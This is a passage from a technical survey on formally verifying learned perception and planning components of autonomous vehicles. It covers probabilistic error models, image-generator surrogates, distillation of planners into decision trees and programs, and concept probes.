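Some perception networks occasionally make large errors, so any error bound that always holds would be too loose to be useful. For example, a detector that misses the stopped vehicle in one frame has in effect reported an empty road. In such cases, a surrogate can assign probabilities to the errors, and the aim is then to calculate how likely a crash is.

Suppose a detector misses the vehicle in 10% of frames, and the car crashes if three misses occur in a row. If the misses are independent, three given frames all fail with probability

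$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

But misses in consecutive frames are rarely independent. If a miss is followed by another miss with probability 0.8, the result is

$$0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.064$$

This is 64 times as high, although both detectors miss exactly 10% of frames overall, so a test that only counts errors can't distinguish them. The second detector has longer runs of misses but starts fewer of them, because after a successful detection it misses the next frame with a probability of only about 2%. Over 50 frames, or five seconds at ten frames per second, the chance of at least one run of three misses is about 4% for the independent detector and 52% for the other.

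*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* took its probabilities from an earlier paper on the same system, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). For each true position, that paper counts how often TaxiNet returned each estimate and uses the frequencies as probabilities in a Markov model, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. This requires only the network's inputs and outputs. The method assumes that the test images for each position are independent samples, and the model draws the error at each step independently, so it could badly underestimate how likely long runs of errors are.

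Lighting is one likely cause of such runs, because a dark taxiway stays dark. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds separate models of TaxiNet for bright and dark conditions. The pooled model it uses for comparison in effect redraws the lighting at each step. To see why this matters, suppose a detector misses 1% of frames in daylight and 19% in the dark, and half of all journeys take place in the dark. The average is again 10%, but the probability of three misses in a row is now

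$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.01^3 + 0.19^3\right) \approx 0.0034$$

Separating the conditions more than triples the estimate, even when misses within each journey are independent. It also shows that nearly all the risk is in the dark, so an engineer could restrict the system to daytime.

### Interval Markov models

Even the 10% is an estimate from a limited number of images. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces each probability with a range. In the resulting interval Markov model, the detection probability can take any value in its range, and a program called a model checker calculates the lowest and highest possible probability of a crash.

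The method constructs the ranges in three steps. First, it divides the distance to the obstacle into bins. Second, it calculates a confidence interval for the detection rate in each bin. If the detector found the obstacle in 900 of 1,000 images, a 95% interval runs from about 88% to 92%. With 20 bins, at least one of these intervals would probably miss the true rate, so the third step is to widen them. To be 95% confident in all 20 at once, each needs a confidence level of 99.75%, which widens the example interval to about 87% to 93%.

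The last step accounts for variation within a bin. The interval covers only the average detection rate, but the detector may find the obstacle more often at the near end of the bin than at the far end. The researchers fit a smooth curve to all the data and measure how much it changes across each bin. If it changes by 4 percentage points, they extend the interval by 4 points at both ends, giving 83% to 97%. Narrow bins need less widening, but they contain fewer images, so their confidence intervals are wider.

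Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on emergency braking in the driving simulator CARLA, with the object detector YOLO11. They collected 181,000 detection results from 500 approaches to a parked red Toyota Prius at a constant 6 metres per second. To estimate the true crash probability, they ran 500 braking trials from 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330, which puts the probability between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence.

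The full method's range of safety probabilities contained this result for every bin width tested. A simpler version without the widening for variation inside bins was correct only for narrow bins, and the simplest model, which used the measured detection rates without confidence intervals, was never correct. The braking system clearly performed very badly, and the experiment shows that the full method didn't make it look safer than it was, whereas the simplest model did.

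The guarantee rests on two assumptions that the data don't establish. The first is that the fitted curve captures all the variation within a bin, which the paper states and leaves for future work. The second is that detection results are independent of each other. The confidence interval formula treats the 181,000 results as independent samples, but each approach supplied about 360 pictures of the same car from slightly different distances. The model also assumes independence when it draws a new detection result at each step.

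Widening the interval around the miss rate does little to account for dependence between frames. If the miss rate in the earlier example could be anywhere from 8% to 12%, the worst case for three independent misses would be $0.12^3$, or about 0.0017, which is still far below 0.064. Engineers can account for dependence better by including the previous frame's result in the model's state and estimating separate miss rates for frames that follow a detection and frames that follow a miss.

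### Generating the camera images

A contract or an error bound can only be used if there is a point where perception passes an estimate to the planner. A single network that maps images to steering has no such point, so the surrogate has to produce the network's input images.

Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues introduced this approach for a taxiing aircraft in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). They replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Their generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers called latents, which account for differences between pictures taken at the same position. They then joined the generator to the control network. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in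 Continuous Time* (2024) explains that the combined network's inputs are the few numbers that describe the state, so verifiers built for small inputs can handle it.

To make the calculation manageable, the researchers trained a smaller network to imitate the GAN and used images of only 8 by 16 pixels. They proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway throughout its journey from a large region of starting states, for every image that the generator can produce.

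As in other closed-loop proofs, the bounds become looser with each step. Suppose a group of starting states includes cars between 10 and 12 metres from an obstacle, and the controller brakes hard at 10 metres and gently at 12. If the verifier calculates the range of distances and the range of braking separately, it also has to consider a car at 10 metres that brakes gently. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reduces this error by combining the equations of motion with the generator and controller, which keeps each distance paired with its own braking. It also joins several steps into one larger network so that the verifier can bound them all at once.

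### World models

Later papers changed the generator itself. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that latents make verification needlessly hard. A GAN's latents have no physical meaning, so nobody knows which values correspond to realistic images, and a verifier has to allow a wide range. The paper proposes a world model, a network that learns to generate what a sensor would observe. This one has no latents and produces exactly one image for each state.

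The world model was trained to reproduce mainly the parts of the image that matter to the controller. These were found by covering small patches of each training image and measuring how much the controller's action changed. Training also penalised the world model whenever the controller reacted differently to the generated image and the real one. On four simulated tasks, the bounds on how well the system met its requirement were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

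The improvement was smallest in the braking task, which matters most for driving. The car's simulated path with the world model differed from its path with real camera frames by 4.45% of the range of possible states, compared with 5.26% for the GAN. Within the time limit, the verifier left 56% of the starting states undecided, even though they covered only distances of 6 to 8 metres and the simulation lasted only two seconds. Removing the latents also removes variation in weather and light, so the proof covers only one image of each scene.

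*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) returns to latents, but each one now stands for a physical quantity, such as the lighting, with a stated range. This makes them more useful, because a proof over all their values covers a set of conditions that we can describe.

The verifier lets the latents take new values at every step, although real lighting rarely changes twenty times a second. This is cautious in a proof that has to cover every possible sequence, because those include steady darkness. But in a probabilistic model, redrawing the lighting at every step can make a crash seem less likely than it is, as the daylight example showed.

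The researchers tested their methods on a braking problem that Cai and colleagues introduced. The car starts up to 60 metres from an obstacle at up to 30 metres per second, and a grid divides these starting conditions into 10,000 cells. The images are 32 by 32 pixels.

| Image generator | Verification method | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
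| GAN, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Both teams used the same GAN, so the progress on the greyscale problem came from better verification. Akinwande and colleagues calculated forwards from the starting states and backwards from the crash, and the backward calculations settled over half of the cells they proved safe. In the colour problem, they had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells, and they estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

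In most of the cells found unsafe, the car cannot physically stop in time. It can decelerate at no more than 7.9 metres per second squared, so at 30 metres per second it needs about 57 metres to stop. From roughly 32% of the starting conditions, it would hit the obstacle even with full braking from the first moment. The verifier therefore proved the greyscale system safe almost everywhere that safety was possible.

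The colour world model has only 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the earlier colour GAN, and reproduces unseen frames more accurately. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, it scored 0.823 and the GAN 0.489. The perception network remains a bottleneck. For the results in the table, the researchers replaced the original network, which used attention (the core operation in transformers), with a simpler convolutional one. In runs of about ten GPU-hours each, they proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and only 10 with an attention network of the original size, although the attention network's distance errors were less than half as large.

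### Generated images and real roads

The main objection to image generators is that the proof covers only the images they can produce, which is also true of renderers. The detector discussed earlier missed traffic cones when there was an orange vehicle behind them. A generator trained without images of orange vehicles would probably not produce one, so a verifier might prove that the car always avoids the cones despite this flaw. Raising the generator's average accuracy doesn't solve this, because leaving out one scene in ten thousand hardly affects the average.

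Generated images can also differ from real ones in ways that people don't notice but that change the controller's action. Geng and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing the controller's actions on real and generated images, but only for sampled images. They also found that a world model trained too heavily to match the actions fits one controller and reproduces the camera's images less accurately. Both world-model papers state that their proofs hold only for the surrogate system, and both report accuracy on simulated images.

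One reply is to make the surrogate broader than the evidence requires. Suppose the distance estimates from generated and real images differ by up to two metres in tests. The verifier could allow for an error of two metres either way in every estimate. This covers small errors in the generator, including many that nobody can see, and conformal prediction can give a probability that the allowance is large enough. But a wider allowance makes the proof harder, and one derived from familiar scenes may be far too small for an unfamiliar one, such as a scene with an orange vehicle.

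Confidence levels, as in the work of Cleaveland and colleagues, replace the claim that the car never crashes with a claim about how often it crashes, which a finite set of images can better support. The new claim still applies only to driving that resembles the test data, and at a 95% confidence level the method may give a wrong range in up to 5% of its uses.

Run-time checks deal with unfamiliar situations when they arise, so engineers don't have to foresee each one. They work best if the system can do something safe when a check fails. An aircraft on a taxiway can usually stop, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway may have no safe option for several seconds. The check must also detect the violation. The Audi monitor compares internal values with recorded ranges, which is easy, but a monitor for an image generator would have to determine whether the generator could have produced the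 current picture.

For cars with separate perception and planning, error bounds therefore seem a better choice than image generators. Engineers can use a laser scanner on every drive to test whether an estimated distance is within three metres of the true one, and they can look for the conditions in which it isn't. Nobody can list the images that a generator leaves out. Systems that go straight from images to steering may need a generator anyway, but these two world-model papers are still far from the scale of a driving model such as Alpamayo 2 Super, which takes images from up to seven cameras. The largest images in the papers were 96 by 96 pixels in greyscale.

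## Can a learned planner be rewritten as a decision tree or program?

Researchers have rewritten several small learned planners as decision trees, short programs or finite automata, in some cases with no measurable loss of performance. They usually do this by distillation, training the simpler model to copy the network's outputs. Distillation works best when the planner's inputs are a few meaningful quantities, such as distance and speed, and it fails on raw camera images.

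### A braking rule

In a planner's decision tree, each test usually compares one input with a threshold, and the last test leads to an action. Suppose distillation turns a braking planner into a tree with a single test. If the stopped vehicle ahead is less than 30 metres away, the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and otherwise it keeps its speed. If the brakes respond after 0.1 seconds, a car travelling at speed $v$ needs this distance to stop:

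$$0.1\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 8}$$

At 20 metres per second this comes to 2 plus 25, or 27 metres, so the rule is safe at that speed if the car is at least 30 metres away when the vehicle comes into view. At 22 metres per second the car needs about 32.5 metres to stop, so from 30 metres away it hits the vehicle at roughly 6 metres per second. The highest safe speed is about 21.1 metres per second.

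An engineer can also use this calculation to repair the tree. A second test could make the car brake at 45 metres whenever its speed is above 21 metres per second, which is safe up to 26 metres per second. The calculation can also include the perception error from the previous section. If the network can overstate the distance by three metres, a car travelling at 20 metres per second might not start braking until it is 27 metres away, and it needs almost all of that distance to stop.

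### Why plain imitation drifts

The obvious way to distil a planner is to record the network's action in each situation it meets while driving, then fit a tree to those records. The tree can match the network in nearly every recorded situation and still drive badly, because a small error can take it into situations that were not recorded. The network that learned to steer from human drivers had the same problem.

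*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how quickly such errors can add up. If the copy makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations its teacher visits, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ decisions, instead of $T\epsilon$. With 100 decisions and an error rate of 0.1%, a copy that always recovered would make 0.1 mistakes on average, while one that got every decision wrong after its first mistake would average about 5.

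Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). It runs the copy, asks the teacher for the right action in every situation the copy reached, adds these examples to the data and refits the copy to all of it. They tested it on the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human providing the correct steering. Under plain imitation, extra laps did not reduce the number of times the kart fell off the track, because the human's laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., plain imitation often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the teacher always jumped well before reaching one and the copy had no examples of getting free.

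Labelling all these extra situations is tedious for a human teacher, but in distillation the teacher is a network, which can label a million of them with little compute.

### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted DAgger to decision trees. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Run the current planner and record the states it visits. In the first round this is the network, and after that it is the latest tree.
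2. Label each state with the action the network would take, and add the results to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all the data, picking a state more often if a mistake there would be costly.
4. Fit a decision tree to this training set with a standard algorithm.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds and keep the tree that does best in tests.

The main change from DAgger is the weighting in step 3. Let $V(s)$ be the total future reward if the network chooses every action from state $s$ onwards. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total if the car first takes action $a$ and the network chooses every action after that. The weight of a state is

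$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

VIPER weights each state by how much reward the worst possible action would lose. Suppose the network's expected reward on an empty road is 100 and the worst action reduces it to 98, which gives a weight of 2. Just before the last point at which the car can stop for a vehicle, the expected reward might be 96, while the worst action leads to a crash and a reward of 0. That state has a weight of 96, so VIPER picks it 48 times as often as the empty road. A small tree cannot copy everything the network does, and the weights focus its few tests on the states where a bad action would lose the most reward.

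Some networks output only action probabilities, without estimates of future reward. For these, VIPER uses the logarithms of the probabilities in place of $Q$. This is a weaker guide to how much the choice of action matters, since a network may strongly prefer one action in a state where the choice hardly matters.

Bastani and colleagues also constructed a task that shows why simple agreement with the teacher is a poor target. In this task, a policy that differs from the teacher in a single state along its path receives no reward, while another that differs in nearly every state receives almost the maximum. Their proof that weighting helps does not strictly cover VIPER, because it assumes a kind of training problem that does not include fitting decision trees.

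In the original 2018 results, a tree with 769 nodes (tests and final actions together) achieved the maximum score of 21 points on the Atari game Pong, as the network did. A tree trained with DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. Calculating how far the inputs could move before the 769-node tree's action changed took under three seconds for each of five random game states. On a comparable network, the verifier Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds for four of these states and did not finish the fifth within an hour. Current verifiers are much faster than Reluplex, so the gap has probably narrowed.

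For a simplified Pong in which the ball bounces off a wall, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that never lost in 50 test games. A solver then found that the tree could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers added one test at the top of the tree and used the solver to prove, in under five seconds, that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked.

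### Checking longer runs

The best-known VIPER proof is narrow. It concerns the cart-pole task, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Bastani and colleagues proved that a tree with three nodes keeps the pole up for the first 10 time steps under a simplified version of the physics.

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) checked the safety of cart-pole trees over 200 steps. The researchers trained new trees, some with VIPER and others directly from rewards without a network to copy. They selected three of each, all with nearly perfect average scores. The verifier confirmed that all six were safe for 10 steps but could not prove any of them safe for 200. The researchers found actual failures in two of the VIPER trees. One of these failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states, so random testing would take about 8 million tries on average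 to find one failure.

Their verifier starts with the set of all starting states and splits it along the tree's thresholds. Within each piece the tree always chooses the same action, so the verifier can calculate where the whole piece moves in the next step. It then splits the results and repeats the process. If a piece may leave the safe region, the verifier traces it back several steps, and training resumes from there. The researchers applied this loop of verification and training to the directly trained trees. In a task where a car has to build up enough speed to escape a valley, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree that provably reaches the goal from every starting state within 200 steps. Without the verifier's counterexamples, 46 runs did.

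Cart-pole was harder. The average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. Most runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory. Each step can split every piece into as many parts as the tree has final actions, so the number of pieces can grow exponentially even though the tree is simple.

### Programs instead of trees

A program can contain formulas and refer to earlier sensor readings, so it can be much shorter than a tree with the same behaviour. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for programs that drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. They first trained a network to drive and wrote a sketch, a template that restricts the program's form. The sketch allowed only if-then-else rules that switch between PID controllers, a standard type of controller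 that responds to the current error, the sum of recent errors and the error's rate of change.

The search tries programs similar to the current one, adjusts their constants and keeps the one whose outputs are closest to the network's. Then the chosen program drives a lap, the network labels the situations it reached, and the search continues with the extra data. This is the program acceleration control ended up with, where $r_t$ is the engine speed at step $t$ on a rescaled measure:

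$$a_t = 3.97\,(g - r_t) + 0.01 \sum_{i=0}^{4} (g - r_{t-i}) + 48.79\,(r_{t-1} - r_t)$$

The target $g$ is 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. An engineer can read off that the car slows down slightly when it is off centre, and that acceleration depends on only two of the 29 sensors.

When either the sketch or the relabelled laps were left out, twelve hours of searching found no program that could complete a lap. Even with both, the programs drove more slowly than the network, taking 61.6 seconds per lap on the easier track, against 54.3 for the network, and 2 minutes 39 seconds on the harder one, against 1 minute 50.

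Verma and colleagues also proved that acceleration changes by less than 0.49 between steps when the engine speed has been nearly constant. They proved limits on the steering and acceleration commands too, but admit that these are not very useful because the simulator already cuts off extreme values. Neither property guarantees that the car stays on the track, so the proofs mainly show that standard tools can analyse such programs.

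The programs completed laps on four tracks they had not trained on, while the networks crashed on all of them. Slower driving, rather than the simplicity of programs, seems to explain much of this difference. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs did better because they drove more slowly, so they trained networks with a reward that put half as much weight on speed. Of 30 networks trained on the easier track, 13 learned to complete it, and about 70% to 75% of those also completed each of the two corresponding unseen tracks. Only four of the 15 networks trained on the harder track learned to complete a lap, but all four also completed both of the other unseen tracks. The low number of successful networks suggests that training them this way is unreliable. A stronger reason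 to use programs than generalisation is that people can read them and tools can check them.

### Planners with memory

An ordinary decision tree has no memory. That is a problem at a stop sign, where the right action depends on whether the car has already stopped. Recurrent networks handle this by passing a list of numbers from each step to the next. A finite automaton is a simpler model with memory. It has a fixed number of states, such as "has not stopped yet" and "has stopped", and rules for moving between them.

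In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used L*, a 1987 algorithm, to extract automata from networks that accept or reject sequences of symbols. L* learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first, a membership query, is whether the network accepts a particular sequence, which is easy to answer by running the network. The second, an equivalence query, is whether a proposed automaton matches the network on all sequences. If it doesn't, the answer must include a sequence on which they differ.

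Equivalence queries are probably too hard to answer exactly, so the method approximates them. It groups the network's internal states into a few regions, which gives a second, rough automaton to compare with the one from L*. Where the two disagree, it runs the network to find out which is wrong. If the L* automaton is wrong, the disagreement is a counterexample. If the rough one is wrong, the method splits one of its regions and tries again. The process ends when the two automata agree, but both could still differ from the network.

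For networks trained on random automata with 10 states, this method usually recovered, within 30 seconds, small automata that agreed with the network on over 99% of test sequences. It also exposed faults that ordinary tests had missed. One network had learned to recognise simple e-mail addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. However, it did not extract a useful automaton from this network. After about three minutes it had produced one with 134 states that was hardly better than guessing on the training data, and the next refinement ran out of time.

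To use this method on a planner, engineers would have to turn the sensor readings into a small set of symbols, such as "sign ahead" and "standing still". If the network's behaviour depends on exact distances, there may be no small automaton that reproduces it.

### Drones that exchange messages

*MAVIPER* (2022) extended VIPER to settings where several learned planners affect each other. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) connected distillation to a model checker. In its main simulation, five drones search for three targets on a 20-by-20 grid and send each other messages from a vocabulary of 128 codes. Each drone has its own network, which chooses whether to stay or move in one of four directions.

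Farooq and Iqbal fitted a tree to each network using 100,000 recorded decisions, without VIPER's weighting. Trees that used the drones' raw observations, a list of 14 numbers, matched the networks on only 78.2% of decisions. The researchers therefore designed 50 candidate features, and fidelity rose as they added each group:

| Inputs to the trees | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Raw observations | 78.2% |
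| With spatial features, such as the distance to the nearest target | 89.4% |
| With communication features, such as the codes received | 94.7% |
| With task features, such as the time remaining | 97.9% |

They then translated the trees into the language of PRISM, a model checker for systems with random behaviour. A model checker explores every possible run of a finite model, as Manganaris and colleagues explain, so every test in the trees had to use quantities from that model. For instance, they changed "distance at most 3.5" to "squared distance at most 12", which PRISM can evaluate with whole numbers.

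A model of all five drones would have been too large, so the researchers calculated the collision probability for each of the 10 pairs and added the results. If the figure for each pair is correct, the sum cannot understate the true probability. PRISM checked 18 properties in 52 minutes, and 16 held, including all five safety properties. The collision probability was 0.3%, below the chosen limit of 1%. The other two properties failed because the drones found all three targets in only 43.8% of runs, below the required 50%, and did not divide up their roles as clearly as required.

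The 0.3% is an estimate that depends on the model, and Farooq and Iqbal say they do not claim it as a conservative upper bound. When they analysed one pair of drones, they represented the others by their average behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs. They expect that using ranges instead of single probabilities, as in the interval Markov models for perception, would raise the figure to about 0.8%. The grid also leaves out wind, momentum and almost everything else that makes flying difficult.

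### How large does the copy have to be?

The one-unit planner from the start of the report brakes whenever the distance in metres is less than four times the speed in metres per second. A program can contain this formula directly, but a decision tree that tests one input at a time has to approximate it. On a chart of speed against distance, the boundary is a diagonal line, and the tree replaces it with a staircase. With eight equal steps between 0 and 20 metres per second, the braking distance can be wrong by up to 10 metres at the end of a step. Reducing this error to 1 metre takes 80 steps. If the boundary depended in the same way on the other vehicle's speed, 80 steps for each speed would give 6,400 combinations.

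These are some of the reported sizes and results, with scores for the first three tasks and lap times for the last two:

| Task | Source | Extracted model | Result | Network's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Bastani and colleagues | Tree, 3 nodes | 200 | 200 |
| Atari Pong | Bastani and colleagues | Tree, 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| Simulated running robot | Bastani and colleagues | Tree, 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 |
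| Easier race track | Verma and colleagues | Short program | 61.6 s | 54.3 s |
| Harder race track | Verma and colleagues | Short program | 158.9 s | 109.7 s |

The last small gains in performance often require much larger trees. VIPER needed 127 nodes to score 20 points in Pong and 769 to score 21. In the drone study, increasing the trees' maximum depth from 15 to 20 tests more than doubled their size but raised fidelity only from 97.9% to 98.3%. Some of this size is avoidable, as *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

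A computer can handle a tree with thousands of nodes, but a person cannot understand all of it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a deep tree explainable, because anyone can look up which tests led to a particular action, but not interpretable, because people cannot work through its decisions themselves. Each of the drone trees had about 1,800 tests. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors look only at the branches that lead to likely collisions, which contain 8 to 15 nodes. That seems sensible for finding faults, but the auditor then has to rely on the verifier for the rest of the tree.

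### Why pixels defeat the method

A test such as "distance under 30 metres" means the same thing in every scene, while the meaning of "pixel 40,512 is brighter than 0.6" varies because the pixel may show a vehicle in one image and the sky in the next.

Depth also limits how much of an image a tree can use. A tree of depth 15 makes at most 15 comparisons before it chooses an action, so it uses at most 15 of the 1.8 million values in a 1000 by 600 colour image. A distant vehicle measuring 40 by 30 pixels covers 0.2% of the image, and 15 randomly placed tests would miss it about 97% of the time. A network avoids this by combining all the pixels in its weighted sums.

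In Pong, the network that Bastani and colleagues copied took images as input, but their decision tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, which another program had extracted from the images. They consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, because most proofs need a model of how such quantities change anyway. That is fair for planning, but a car with a verified tree still needs a contract or an error bound for its perception network. Engineers who want to distil a single network that maps images to steering must first find suitable quantities for the tree to use, and the network may not output any.

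### Running the tree or explaining the network

A proof about the tree covers the car's planner only if the car runs the tree. If engineers keep the network in the car and use the tree to explain it, the two may produce different plans.

In the simplified Pong game, for example, the solver's counterexample revealed a fault in the tree, but the original network did not lose from that starting position. Finding the fault was valuable if the tree was going to play the game, and the repair fixed it. Someone using the tree to understand the network would have looked for a fault that wasn't there. The network might also have had faults that the tree did not copy.

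This difficulty remains even when fidelity is high. At 97.9% fidelity, a drone's tree differs from its network about four times in a 200-step episode, and a single wrong move can cause a collision. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) describes a small planner whose weights a language model wrote directly. Editing the weights to match a set of optimal actions raised the planner's accuracy to 98.4% but made it violate a safety requirement it had previously met.

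If a planner has few enough possible states to list, engineers may not need a decision tree or program that copies it. Gross uses a tool called COOL-MC, which starts in the initial state, runs the network to get its action, adds the states that could follow, and repeats this for every state it reaches. A model checker then calculates the probability that the network meets the requirement. No fidelity is lost, because the tool runs the network itself. This becomes impractical when there are too many states to list, as with exact speeds and distances.

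Another option is to keep the network as the planner and add a simple rule that overrides it when safety requires, which König and colleagues call shielding. The braking rule could be the shield, applying the brakes whenever the car comes within its stopping distance, regardless of the network's output. The shield needs its own proof and has to stay in the car, but it can be far simpler than a full copy of the planner.

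If a tree performs as well as the network, it is better to run the tree. Bastani and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that networks often do better because they are easier to train, not because simpler models can't represent the same behaviour. If so, a network can be used to train the simpler planner during development and then be left out of the car. The evidence for this comes from games and small control tasks, though, and even there the simpler planner can perform worse, as its slower lap times in TORCS show.

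## Which human concepts can be read out of a network?

A network that maps images straight to steering may calculate something like distances and speeds internally, even if it never outputs them. Researchers can often find human concepts, such as "close to a cyclist" or "the road bends right", in the network's activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes an image. It is much harder to show that the network bases its decisions on those concepts, and a proof about a concept the planner ignores would not establish anything about how the car drives.

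### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a network's activations whether a concept is present. Suppose researchers want to find out whether a driving network registers that the vehicle ahead is moving. They run the network on a few thousand labelled images and record the list of activations $h$ in one layer each time. Then they fit a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the probability

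$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for images with a moving vehicle and close to 0 for the others. The driving network's own weights stay fixed. If the probe also works on new images, the layer contains the information in a form that a single weighted sum can extract. The small network that Cheng and colleagues trained to recognise right bends from the Audi network's internal values did much the same job.

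A probe can score high without detecting the concept. If only 5% of the images contain a cyclist, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 95% of the time. A probe can also learn something that merely correlates with the concept. If nearly all the stationary vehicles in the labelled images have their brake lights on, the probe may respond to red lights and fail on parked cars. A low score doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the layer may hold it in a form that no weighted sum can extract. For example, two units might be both active or both inactive when the vehicle ahead is in the same lane, with only one of them active otherwise.

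### Information that the planner ignores

Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present. To see why, take the one-unit braking planner and give it a hidden layer that also registers whether the vehicle ahead is moving. Let $m$ be 1 if it is moving and 0 if it isn't:

$$h_1 = 0.25\,d + m, \qquad h_2 = m, \qquad h_3 = v, \qquad a = \max(0,\; h_3 - h_1 + h_2)$$

A probe can read $m$ from the second unit without error. But $m$ cancels out in the last step, so the deceleration is still $v - 0.25\,d$. When $v$ is 15 metres per second and $d$ is 40 metres, the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared whether or not the other vehicle is moving.

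Researchers can test whether a network uses a concept by changing an activation while the network runs and checking whether the output changes. This is better evidence than a probe alone, but it can also mislead. If they set $h_2$ to 1 while the vehicle ahead is standing still, the deceleration rises from 5 to 6, which wrongly suggests that the car brakes harder for moving vehicles. The result is misleading because no real scene changes $h_2$ without also changing $h_1$. Editing the scene, or both units together, gives the right answer. The next section covers research that combines probes with such interventions to look for plans in game-playing networks.

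### Specifications about wheels instead of pixels

Probes need labelled examples of every concept. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) avoided this labelling in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* by using CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. CLIP converts images and text into vectors of 512 numbers, and the vectors for a picture and a fitting caption point in similar directions. The researchers got a direction for "metallic" by averaging CLIP's vectors for several captions about metallic objects.

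The network they analysed was ResNet18, which sorted images into ten classes, including trucks and cars. They fitted a linear map $z = Mw + d$ from the classifier's last internal activations $w$ to CLIP's numbers for the same image. The strength of a concept is then the cosine similarity between $z$ and the concept's direction $q$. This makes it possible to write requirements that nobody can express in pixels. One example is that whenever the classifier answers "truck", the concept "wheels" must be stronger than the concept "ears":

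$$\frac{z \cdot q_{\text{wheels}}}{|z|\,|q_{\text{wheels}}|} \;>\; \frac{z \cdot q_{\text{ears}}}{|z|\,|q_{\text{ears}}|}$$

The length $|z|$ cancels from both sides, leaving a linear inequality in $w$. The classifier's final layer is also linear, so a solver can search for a counterexample with linear programming. Each check took at most a few seconds.

The proofs are fast because they leave out most of the network. They cover a box of activations, spanning the lowest to the highest value of each activation over a set of images, like the recorded ranges in the Audi study. Large boxes contained many violations. The violations shrank when the researchers divided the truck images into 11 smaller boxes, but every property held in only two of these, each containing just one valid input. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions and compare the results to local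 robustness proofs.

They also say that the proofs are sound only if the concept map is accurate. If the direction for "wheels" also responds to roads, the proof applies to "wheels or roads" rather than to wheels alone. On test images, most of the expected comparisons held with high probability, though not those involving the concept "text". This is decent evidence for the map, but the definition of a wheel now depends on CLIP's weights, which nobody has verified.

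Even if the map is perfect, such a property shows only that wheels accompany the answer "truck". A classifier that recognised trucks by the motorway behind them could satisfy it too, as long as its activations also registered the wheels. Such properties therefore don't show whether the classifier answers "truck" for the right reasons, although Mangal and colleagues treat them as formal explanations that do.

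For run-time monitoring, concepts only need to correlate with the classifier's errors, so a monitor can filter out likely mistakes even if the classifier doesn't use those concepts. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025) computed a profile of concepts for each new image and compared it with profiles from earlier correct and incorrect answers.

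### Concept bottlenecks

Engineers can also build the network so that its decision has to pass through named concepts. In a concept bottleneck, one part of the network estimates the concepts from the input, and a second part makes the decision from those estimates alone:

$$c = g(x), \qquad y = f(c)$$

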